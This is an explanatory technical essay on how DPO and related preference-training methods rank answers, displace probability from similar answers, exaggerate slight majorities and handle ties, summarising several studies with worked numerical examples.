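The whole-answer figures are below 50% largely because people often prefer the longer answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 60 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −100 and −72, so the rejected answer leads by 28 nats even though the preferred answer has the higher average per token.

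Normalising therefore removes a handicap, but on AlpacaFarm it only raises the models from about 40% to a little above chance. It also changes the measure from the probability of the whole answer to the average per token. *SimPO* (2024), a method that trains directly on this average, treats it as the quantity that affects generation. Under ordinary sampling, though, the preferred answer in the example remains far less likely to appear word for word.

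### How large is the gap to the ideal?

Chen and colleagues report that the four tuned models fall 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median accuracy that perfect training would give. The gap is smallest for Gemma's per-token accuracy (54% against 73%) and largest for Llama 2's whole-answer accuracy (40% against 99%).

The larger figures deserve some caution. AlpacaFarm has four votes per pair, so every observed majority is 75% or 100% once ties are removed, and no pair can appear as a slight preference. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as about 99.9% and tried values of β from 0.01 to 10. At β = 10, a unanimous vote moves the ideal log-ratio by only 0.69 nats. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy they report for whole answers is 90% or 91% for three of the four models, which start from about 42%. That would require the reference to favour the rejected answer by less than 0.69 nats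 on nearly half of all pairs, which is hard to believe for answers dozens of tokens long.

The measured accuracies don't depend on this calculation, and neither does the more direct evidence from watching models train.

### The loss falls, but the order stays the same

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, with three runs per model. They tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it first ranked in the wrong order by the time the validation loss was lowest, which is where a developer would normally stop training. The training loss fell throughout, mostly because the learned margin grew on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after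 the model had begun to overfit.

They explain this with a theorem about the loss on one pair. Let A be the preferred answer and c the reference's lead for the other one:

c = ln(π_ref(B) / π_ref(A))

From the definition of the learned margin, A catches up with B when d = βc. Since the loss on a label for A is −ln σ(d), A is at least as probable as B if and only if

loss ≤ −ln σ(βc)

The table gives this threshold at β = 0.1. Training starts at a loss of 0.693.

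| Reference's lead for B | Loss at which A catches up | Majority that gives this loss under perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 50% |
| Four to one | 0.626 | 53.5% |
| Ten to one | 0.585 | 55.7% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 88.1% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The last column assumes that the data contain every judge's label. Perfect training then makes σ(d) equal to p, so the loss on A's labels is −ln p. For a 55% preference, that is 0.598, which lies between the thresholds for a four-to-one and a ten-to-one lead.

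This also explains how reward accuracy can rise while ranking accuracy hardly changes. Suppose training gives every pair a learned margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1. Reward accuracy is then 100% and the loss has fallen to 0.474, but the log-ratios have moved by only 5 nats. If the reference's leads for the rejected answers are spread evenly between 0 and 50 nats, only one in ten of the wrongly ordered pairs changes order. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest leads were substantially longer than the easy ones, which is consistent with small per-token differences adding up.

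### Does training stop pushing too early?

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The training signal from a pair weakens as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still favours the wrong answer. In their example, β is 1, the reference favours the wrong answer, B, by 3 nats, and the policy has cut this to 1 nat. The pair's weight in the next training step is σ(−2), or about 0.12, compared with 0.5 at the start.

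How much this matters depends on β and on the size of the lead. With β = 0.1, the weight in the same example would be 0.45, so the push would barely have weakened. With the same β but a 50-nat lead for B, the weight would fall to 0.007 before the order changed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, warn that policies can get trapped in an "undesirable solution space", where the ratio has improved but B is still ahead. When the preference is slight, however, such a policy may be optimal under the objective. If B's lead exceeds m/β, perfect RLHF also leaves B ahead, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and so does perfect DPO if the data contain the minority's labels. Their argument that DPO's objective differs from RLHF's applies to data in which the same answer is always labeled as preferred.

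Yuan and colleagues propose replacing the reference's log-ratio with zero wherever the reference favours the rejected answer. They report that this improved results on two win-rate benchmarks by an average of 41.2% relative to DPO. It would help slight preferences too, though not without limit. With all labels kept, A's labels would ignore B's lead while B's labels would still count it, and setting the two pushes equal at the crossing point shows that A wins if

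p / (1 − p) > 2σ(βc)

At β = 0.1, the majority needed to overturn a 20-nat lead falls from 88% to 64%. The new threshold never exceeds two-thirds, but a 55% preference is still too small to overturn a 20-nat lead.

### Likelihood displacement

In case 2 of the first necklace table, both answers lost probability even though their ratio moved the right way. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the preferred answer's log-probability while the training loss goes down. The lost probability may go to answers that are just as good, such as a rewording of A, or to much worse ones.

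They demonstrated it in a simple setting where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to indicate in one token whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
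|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing. But in the OLMo case, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes". This would count as a success under ranking accuracy, since "No" remained more likely than "Never" throughout.

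### Why similar answers lose probability together

A language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h, and each token z as another list, w_z. The token's score is the product h · w_z, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Raising the log-ratio of A to B by changing h means moving h in the direction w_A − w_B. Every token's score then changes in proportion to

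w_z · (w_A − w_B)

If A and B are alike, the subtraction cancels most of what they share and leaves what sets them apart. An unrelated or opposite token may have more of what is left than A does.

In the invented example below, the first number in each vector measures how negative the word is, and the second measures how plain it is. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 2), so "No" is less negative and plainer. The token vectors stay fixed, and h moves by this difference.

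| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 10% | 87% |

Training has widened the gap between "No" and "Never" by 5 nats, as the label required. But "Yes" is plainer and less negative than "Never", so it gains more than "No" does.

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H_A be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts A's tokens, and H_B the same for B. Then

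CHES = H_A · H_B − H_A · H_A

A higher CHES score means the two answers are more alike in the model's own representation. To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers' log-probability fell more for pairs with higher scores and rose for pairs with the lowest scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final embeddings alone predicted this drop.

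The supervised training that often comes before DPO may also help explain why preferred answers lose probability. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from the average of ln(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the reference. This average equals minus a divergence, so it starts at zero and cannot rise above it. If supervised training has already taught the reference to imitate the preferred answers, those answers resemble its own samples and should lose probability too. In an experiment on summaries, the preferred answers fell below their starting point after supervised training but stayed above it without that step. However, Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without supervised training, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

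Newer work still reports displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO in a model that handles images and text. The implicit reward, which is β times the log of an answer's probability relative to the reference, fell to about +2 for the preferred answers and −25 for the rejected ones. Although the reward for the preferred answers had dropped from an earlier peak, +2 still means they were more probable than before training, so this partial reversal is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. It does show that nearly all of a learned margin can come from making the rejected answer less probable.

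### A model trained to refuse that refused less

In their most important experiment, Razin and colleagues used the models' own answers. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, they sampled two answers and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal beat a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, they used a reward model to choose the winner.

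After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates also fell on prompts held out of training. The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals on more than 70% of the prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made them less likely to refuse at all, just as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes".

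When Razin and colleagues chose the winner between two answers of the same kind at random, the results were similar. The damage therefore came from training on two answers that were nearly the same, not from the reward model's fine distinctions. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less.

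### Similar answers and evenly liked answers

Pairs of answers that look alike are easy to confuse with pairs that people like equally. Both are "hard" in some sense, but for different reasons.

| | Judges clearly prefer one | Judges are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers | "Take one tablet" and "Take ten tablets" | Two differently worded refusals |
| Different answers | A correct proof and an off-topic poem | A case for a gold necklace and a case for a weekend trip |

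When people like two answers about equally, the label may favor the wrong one. Displacement is a separate risk that arises when the answers are similar, and it can occur even when the label is certain. For example, the tablet answers could both lose probability although every judge agrees. A near-even split between a necklace and a trip gives no particular reason to expect displacement, because those answers are different. The short recommendations of gold and silver carry both risks, and a model trained on them might end up recommending platinum.

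Pang and colleagues define a difficult pair by the gap between its answers' ratings, but attribute the harm from such pairs to displacement between nearly identical answers. Answers with similar ratings aren't necessarily worded similarly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) distinguishes low-margin pairs from pairs with corrupted labels, and notes that studies blaming displacement on similar answers have measured similarity in different ways.

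### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does, but do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. A model could rank every pair in a dataset correctly and still write poorly, because ranking accuracy does not measure the quality of what the model writes.

In the Pythia experiment described earlier, ranking accuracy and the win rate on 500 answers first rose together, then went in opposite directions as the model's weights moved further from the reference model's. The loss on test data was still falling at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

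Chen and colleagues also multiplied the reference's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2 and trained a Pythia 2.8B model at each setting. With factors of 1.25 or more, which keep the reference influential, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. When the reference had less influence, the models moved further from it and ranked more pairs correctly, but their win rates fell. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

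*Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares ranking accuracy and reward accuracy with win rate and concludes that comparison data justify only win rate. But win rate is not very sensitive to whether a model chooses the preferred answer in close pairs. A model that always recommends gold beats one that always recommends silver 55% of the time. If a tenth of the prompts are this close, choosing the preferred answer on all of them instead of none adds half a percentage point to the win rate against the model that recommends silver, but with 500 judged answers, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about two points.

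### Has the gap narrowed?

There is little sign that newer models reliably put the preferred answer on top, although few measurements are directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues computed whole-answer probabilities on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the best version, trained with SimPO, gave the rejected answer the higher probability on about 45% of pairs. Some of those errors may reflect length, because SimPO trains on the per-token average rather than the whole-answer probability.

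Li's per-token results on Qwen2.5, described earlier, look better, but the 7B model already ranked most of the RewardBench pairs correctly before instruction tuning.

Training on a ranked list of answers may do more than training on pairs. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) found that every ranked method it tested brought the order of answers closer to the target in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Better ordering did not guarantee better answers, since a ranked version of DPO won only 48.6% of comparisons against the untuned Llama 8B model.

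Reward accuracy is not always high either. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Tulu 3 8B model trained with DPO was higher for the preferred answer in 55.4% of pairs. The best dedicated reward model of similar size reached 70.0%. A model that learns a margin with the right sign on its training pairs can therefore do little better than guessing on other kinds of preferences.

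### Training on the policy's own answers

Chen and colleagues suggest that on-policy training, in which judges compare fresh answers from the model being trained, could correct more orders. It could help partly because developers can also update the reference between rounds. Perfect training adds m/β to the log-ratio each round, so k rounds add km/β. At β = 0.1, a 55% preference gains about 2 nats per round and would overturn a 20-nat lead in ten rounds. Those ten rounds have the same effect as a single round with β divided by ten, so they exaggerate slight majorities just as strongly.

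Sampling also limits which pairs judges see. If a short answer is 485 million times less probable than its rival, the model will practically never produce it, so judges won't get the chance to prefer it.

There is little evidence that on-policy training reverses the order of more pairs. RLHF usually trains on the policy's own answers, yet the Llama 2 and Gemma models in the AlpacaFarm table ranked pairs no better than the DPO models by whole-answer probability. That test used other models' answers, so it doesn't show how the Llama 2 and Gemma models order their own. The refusal experiment did use the models' own answers, but Razin and colleagues measured probabilities and refusal rates, not how many pairs changed order. Their experiment does show that on-policy data don't prevent displacement. A model that already behaves consistently may even produce more pairs of similar answers.

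### Results by size of margin

Pang and colleagues come closest to reporting results by strength of preference. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. With smaller gaps, the training loss fell more slowly, and reward accuracy, the learned margin and the win rate were lower. They did not report ranking accuracy. They also grouped pairs by ratings alone, so their results don't separate the effect of weak preferences from that of similar wording.

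In their one result for ties, Chen and colleagues recalculated accuracy on AlpacaFarm with tied pairs included, counting a tie as correct only if the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Whole-answer accuracy for the Zephyr DPO model fell from 42.1% to 36.4%, and the other models showed similar drops, as expected if the models rarely gave tied answers nearly equal probability. However, they cannot have used exactly the rule they printed, which accepts any difference in probability below 0.01. Long answers have such small probabilities that almost every tie would pass, and accuracy would have risen.

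None of these measurements distinguishes a 55% majority from a 95% one, so we still have no measurement of how often training puts a slightly preferred answer on top, even for the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

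## What happens to answer probabilities when opinion is almost evenly split?

When people firmly disagree, a model's answer probabilities matter as well as its most likely answer. If 55% of people want gold and 45% want silver, a model that recommends gold 99% of the time matches the majority but almost never recommends silver. Datasets with one to four votes per pair can't show how often this happens, because they don't record the true split. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the split themselves.

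### Training on controlled mixtures of opinion

The questions come from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans between 2017 and 2021. The study used only questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions for Democrats versus Republicans, 156 for college graduates versus people with at most a high school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

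They trained on half of each set, after expanding every training question into 25 reworded versions. For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In the DPO version, every example contains both groups' answers, and the mixture sets how often each group's answer is marked as preferred. The data therefore include the minority's labels, as the ideal formula requires.

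Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, none of which had been instruction-tuned. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach every model to reply with an option number. They then trained some models with DPO (β = 0.1), some with GRPO, and some with both, in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Liu and colleagues rewarded answers that matched a target drawn at random in the mixture's proportions, and did not penalise moving away from the reference model. All stages before the last used a balanced mixture.

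Two scores summarise the result:

agreement = questions where the model's top answer matches group 1's / questions where it matches either group's

amplification = how much further the agreement is from 50% than the mixture is, on the same side

A model trained on 60% Democratic answers that agrees with Democrats on 75% of the questions has an amplification of 15 points.

### How far the models overshoot

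The table shows amplification scores averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups, for mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
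| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Training amplified the imbalance on the covered questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama agreed with Democrats on 72% of the covered questions after supervised training alone and on 75% after DPO. Changing the random seed typically moved Llama's agreement by two to six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overshoot. The overshoot persisted when Liu and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters, started from instruction-tuned models, or added five times as many general knowledge questions to the supervised training. On other questions, the models moved towards the more common opinion in the training data, but usually by less than the mixture would imply.

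The models may have learned option numbers as much as opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, training on a larger share of Democratic answers usually made the models agree with Democrats less. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the mixture, especially after DPO or GRPO. The scores are therefore better evidence of how a mixture of labels affects training than of what the models would tell a user about politics.

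### Amplified answers can come from matched probabilities

Agreement counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose 60% of the labels on every question are Democratic, and the model learns to give the Democratic answer a probability of 60%. The Democratic answer is then the most probable one on every question, so agreement is 100% and amplification is 40 points, even though the model's probabilities match the data exactly.

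The labels probably don't split 60:40 on every question. If they were assigned at random across the 25 versions of each question, 85% of the questions would have mostly Democratic labels in a mixture that is 60% Democratic, and 98% would in one that is 70% Democratic. A model that picks the more frequent label for each question would amplify the imbalance at least as much as most of these models did. For example, when 70% of the labels favoured college graduates, Llama's agreement with college graduates after DPO was 97%.

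Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and recalculated agreement from the full distributions:

agreement = 1/2 + (distance to group 2 − distance to group 1) / (2 × distance between the groups)

Amplification persisted on the covered questions but shrank on every path, most after supervised training alone. This version still can't isolate distorted probabilities when the two groups answer similarly, as they do on many of these questions. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose option A, a model that gives A a 60% probability exceeds the Democrats' share and scores 100%. If the groups' shares are 90% and 10%, the same model scores 62.5%.

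### Confidence at an even split

A more direct measure is how concentrated the model's probabilities are. For a question with k options, Liu and colleagues define

confidence = 1 − H / ln k

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ π ln π. Confidence is 0 when all the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. The table shows the average confidence on covered questions after training on a 50:50 mixture. The last column gives the leading answer's probability on a two-option question with that confidence.

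| Training path | Confidence | Leading answer, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | below 0.25 | under 79% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | about 0.5 | 89% |
| Supervised, then DPO | about 0.7 | 95% |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | nearly 0.8 | 97% |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | over 0.9 | over 98% |

Some of these questions have more than two options, so an even split between two options produces higher confidence. If two of four options have a probability of 50% each, confidence is 0.5. At a confidence of 0.7, the more likely of those two would have 85% instead of 95%, which is still far from even.

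These models showed little overall preference for either group because they gave a confident Democratic answer to about half of the questions and a confident Republican answer to the rest. A user who asks only one question still gets a one-sided answer.

Uneven labels on individual questions could explain the result after DPO, even though the training set is balanced overall. If a question's labels were exactly tied, perfect training would keep the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and the reference here was the unconfident supervised model. But each question has 25 versions with one label each, so the closest possible split is 13 to 12. If the labels fall at random, 42% of the questions have a split of 15 to 10 or wider.

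At β = 0.1, perfect DPO turns these small imbalances in the labels into large differences in probability. Starting from equal probabilities, a split of 13 to 12 gives the leading answer 69%, and 15 to 10 gives it 98%. Averaged over random splits of 25 labels on two-option questions, confidence would be about 0.6, not far below the 0.7 that Liu and colleagues measured. Supervised training would give the leading answer 52% and 60% in the same two cases, and an average confidence of 0.03. If the labels did fall at random, the small β can therefore explain much of the difference. The models may also have learned the single label on each wording instead of combining the labels across wordings.

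GRPO can become stuck at high confidence for a different reason. With a 50:50 target and no penalty, every division of probability between the two answers earns the same expected reward, so training doesn't push the model back to an even split. And if all eight sampled answers are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This happens less than 1% of the time when the two answers are equally probable, but 66% of the time when one has a probability of 95%. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified least after DPO because the models were already too confident to produce varied samples. The small amplification score on that path therefore doesn't mean that the models' probabilities were close to the mixture.

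After supervised training and GRPO on a balanced mixture, confidence also differed between models, at 0.26 for Qwen, 0.37 for Llama and close to 1 for OLMo.

### Reasoning before answering

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. For the supervised and DPO stages, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each group's answer. Average agreement then rose roughly in line with the mixture, and the amplification scores became negative for the two paths that end in DPO.

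Confidence was still close to 1 at every mixture, so the improvement in agreement doesn't mean that the models represented disagreement on any particular question.

The high confidence is partly due to Liu and colleagues measuring the option probabilities after the model had written one line of reasoning, always taking the most probable next token. Once the model has argued for stricter gun laws, for example, it naturally favors the matching option. If it sampled new reasoning each time, it might argue for different answers, and its overall answers could be closer to an even split than the measured confidence suggests.

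### Balanced training after a one-sided start

Another experiment tested whether balanced data can remove a model's existing preference. Liu and colleagues trained eleven copies of Llama on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, which gave agreement scores from 0% to 99%. They then trained each copy again on all eleven mixtures.

A second round of supervised training largely erased the effect of the first. Agreement crossed 50% when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever the starting preference. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to its starting preference.

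This follows from the two objectives. Supervised training has its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the labels, whatever probabilities it started with. DPO measures changes from a reference, here the copy with the existing preference, so when the labels are exactly tied, it leaves that preference unchanged on average.

The size of the majority needed to reverse a preference with DPO also fits the ideal formula. A copy first trained only on Republican answers still clearly favoured them after DPO on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, was roughly neutral at 70%, and favoured Democratic answers at 80%. At β = 0.1, perfect training on a 60% majority can overturn a lead of up to about 4 nats, and a 70% majority can overturn one of up to about 8.5. The results would therefore make sense if the copy typically favoured the Republican answer by around 8 nats,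 or a few thousand to one, before DPO. However, Liu and colleagues don't report the leads, and DPO may have preserved the old preference partly because it changed the model less, since the supervised stage used a learning rate 40 times higher.

Combining DPO and GRPO made the existing preference harder to remove. When GRPO came last, four of the eleven Llama copies, five of the Qwen copies and eight of the OLMo copies did not reach equal agreement at any mixture. When DPO came last, this was true of three Llama copies, seven Qwen copies and no OLMo copies.

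Models without a strong preference were also easier to sway. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt presenting the opposing group's answer as common, or as the view of most people or researchers. After two training stages, Llama models that had been neutral throughout switched 21% of their answers, while those that had favoured the same party throughout switched at most 2%.

### How the reference's bias enters the result

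In their paper on the algorithmic bias of RLHF, Xiao and colleagues argue that the objective itself distorts the split, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the ideal policy's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by the judges' odds, so they match the judges' odds only if the reference gives both answers equal probability. In the necklace example, gold gets 23% although 55% of judges prefer it.

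Lowering β can't correct this for every pair. A β of about 0.127 would give gold 55% in this case, but it would give gold 83% if the reference had given gold and silver equal probability.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy gives almost no probability to the answer the minority prefers. If the reference gives one of two answers almost no probability, multiplying its odds by 55:45 barely changes them. To see how often references are this one-sided, they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference's share for an answer was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's shares were much more spread out. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, as with the long answers discussed earlier. They prove that using other common measures of divergence from the reference would not remove the bias. Stopping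 training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

At the settings developers normally use, the more obvious danger is that training will exaggerate the majority's advantage. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the usual range of β for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1 and proves that both methods vastly overrepresent the majority when preferences conflict. It applies the same argument to word choice, where training can make a model strongly favor one of two synonyms even if a person only slightly prefers it.

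*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found in an experiment that DPO raised the learned margin for the most common opinions, while the margin for the least common ones stayed negative and fell further. Some of this is unavoidable, because when two groups rank the same two answers in opposite orders, raising one group's margin lowers the other's by the same amount. The margin's sign can be right for only one of the two groups, so to tell whether DPO favored the more common opinion too strongly, we would have to compare the margin's size with the split of opinion.

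Reinforcement learning can also concentrate a model on one kind of answer when no opinions are involved. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pre-trained small models on mixtures of differently formatted mathematics solutions and then rewarded correct answers. The models came to use mostly one format. This was usually the most accurate format, but in one run the model switched almost entirely to a different one and its accuracy fell. The format that took over wasn't always the most common at the start, so the initial balance alone doesn't determine which kind of answer a model ends up giving.

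### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty for leaving the reference with a reward for variety. The policy maximises the average of

r(y) − ln π(y)

The second term is larger for less probable answers, and its average is the policy's entropy. The best policy is

π*(y) = e^r(y) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is the same as for RLHF's ideal policy, with the reference left out. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ratio of A to B is then e^(r(A) − r(B)), or p / (1 − p). A 55:45 preference produces a 55:45 split, whatever the reference favoured.

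They arrived at this term by asking which bonus R(π), depending only on an answer's own probability, would make the matched policy optimal for every set of scores. The bonus has to satisfy

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

The solutions are −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. The C₁ and C₂ terms add only constants to the objective, so −ln π is essentially the only choice.

The method removes the reference's bias, but also its information about which strings of tokens are sensible text. Suppose the reward model scores each of a million nonsensical strings 10 points below a good answer. Each string has only e^−10, or 0.000045, times the good answer's weight, but together they get 98% of the probability. In practice, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was about 2,340 with this method and about 7 with standard RLHF.

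Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a conditional version, which uses −ln π for answers whose probability under the reference model meets a threshold and the ordinary penalty for the rest. In principle, the policy then matches preferences among the answers that meet the threshold.

They tested it on HH-RLHF by generating two answers per prompt and measuring how far the policy's split between them diverged from the reward model's. At β = 1, the average divergence fell 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. Llama's perplexity rose only from 4.8 to 5.6, but its average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

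We can learn little about close pairs from these averages. When the reward model's split is 55:45, the divergence can't exceed 0.80, even if the policy gives all its probability to the less preferred answer. Llama's average of 1.57 must therefore come largely from pairs where the reward model clearly favored one answer and the policy didn't. The test also compared the policy with the reward model's estimates, so it doesn't show that the policy matched the actual split in people's opinions.

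### When should a model match the split?

Xiao and colleagues want answer probabilities to match people's preferences only on prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste. That excludes factual questions, since a model shouldn't repeat a misconception as often as people believe it. If 55% of people prefer a false answer, giving it 55% of the time is better than amplifying the majority, but neither is acceptable.

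Even for matters of taste, an individual user may do better with the majority's answer. If 55% of people prefer gold and 45% prefer silver, a model that always recommends gold matches a randomly chosen person's preference 55% of the time. A model that recommends gold 55% of the time and silver 45% of the time matches it only 50.5% of the time, because its choice is unrelated to the person's. With a 75% majority, the difference grows from 4.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

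The case for matching answer probabilities to the split in opinion is stronger when many people depend on the same model, or when someone uses it to learn what a population wants. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If the model names the more popular dish every time, the chain can't learn from its answers whether customers split 90:10 or 55:45. The model could report the split in words, but Liu and colleagues caution that a stated distribution may not match the model's own answer probabilities.

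Matching the population also differs from treating groups equally. Liu and colleagues want a model to favour neither of two groups, so they aim for an agreement of 50%. When one group is much smaller than the other, as with evangelical Protestants and all other respondents, equal agreement gives the smaller group more weight than its share of the population.

A model can sometimes avoid choosing between two opinions by asking which one the user holds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, trained models on both sides of value conflicts, such as taking or avoiding a risk, with the desired side stated in the prompt. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on one side only, it chose a suitable answer 85% of the time when asked for that side but 35% when asked for the other. Their paired method raised these figures to 88% and 82%. Ordinary supervised training on both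 sides reached 85% and 74%, so most of the improvement came from including both sides.

A question that divides the population can have a clear answer when the prompt states the user's preference. Further training could weaken the model's ability to use that preference. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) studies this loss in experiments that include training GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs in which the same side always wins. Many users don't state a preference, so developers still have to decide how the model should answer them.

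## What happens when ties are labelled as ties?

A DPO dataset has fields for the chosen and rejected answers, but none for recording that a judge found the two equally good. The DPO loss can't represent a tie either, because it uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to 1.

Developers have mostly left tied pairs out of their training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite Llama 3 and Qwen2, two families of open models from 2024. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs of similar answers and kept those with a clearer winner. For Qwen2, Alibaba used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers and paired only those.

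Some ties are recorded in preference data as wins. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers call her a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 scored both at 8.5. The dataset still lists one as chosen and the other as rejected, and DPO treats that label like any other.

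### Adding a third outcome

Statisticians have already dealt with ties in sport and other contests. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to include ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson extended it differently in 1970. Both versions give each answer a strength λ = e^r, where r is its score, and add a parameter ν (nu) that controls how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper assume a threshold of perception. A judge perceives the difference between two scores with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds ln ν. This gives

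P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [ (λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A) ]

At ν = 1 the threshold is zero and ties disappear.

Davidson instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

Strengths of 5 and 5 have a geometric mean of 5, while strengths of 9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 3, so ties become less likely as the answers move apart. Davidson's version also keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at λ_A/λ_B. Among judges who choose an answer, the log-odds are therefore still the difference between the scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper's version doesn't have this property.

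Chen, Yang and colleagues set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and to 1 in the Davidson model. With either setting, two equally strong answers have a 50% chance of tying.

| Score difference | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley-Terry | 50% | – | 50% |
| 0 | Rao-Kupper | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | Davidson | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | Bradley-Terry | 88% | – | 12% |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% |
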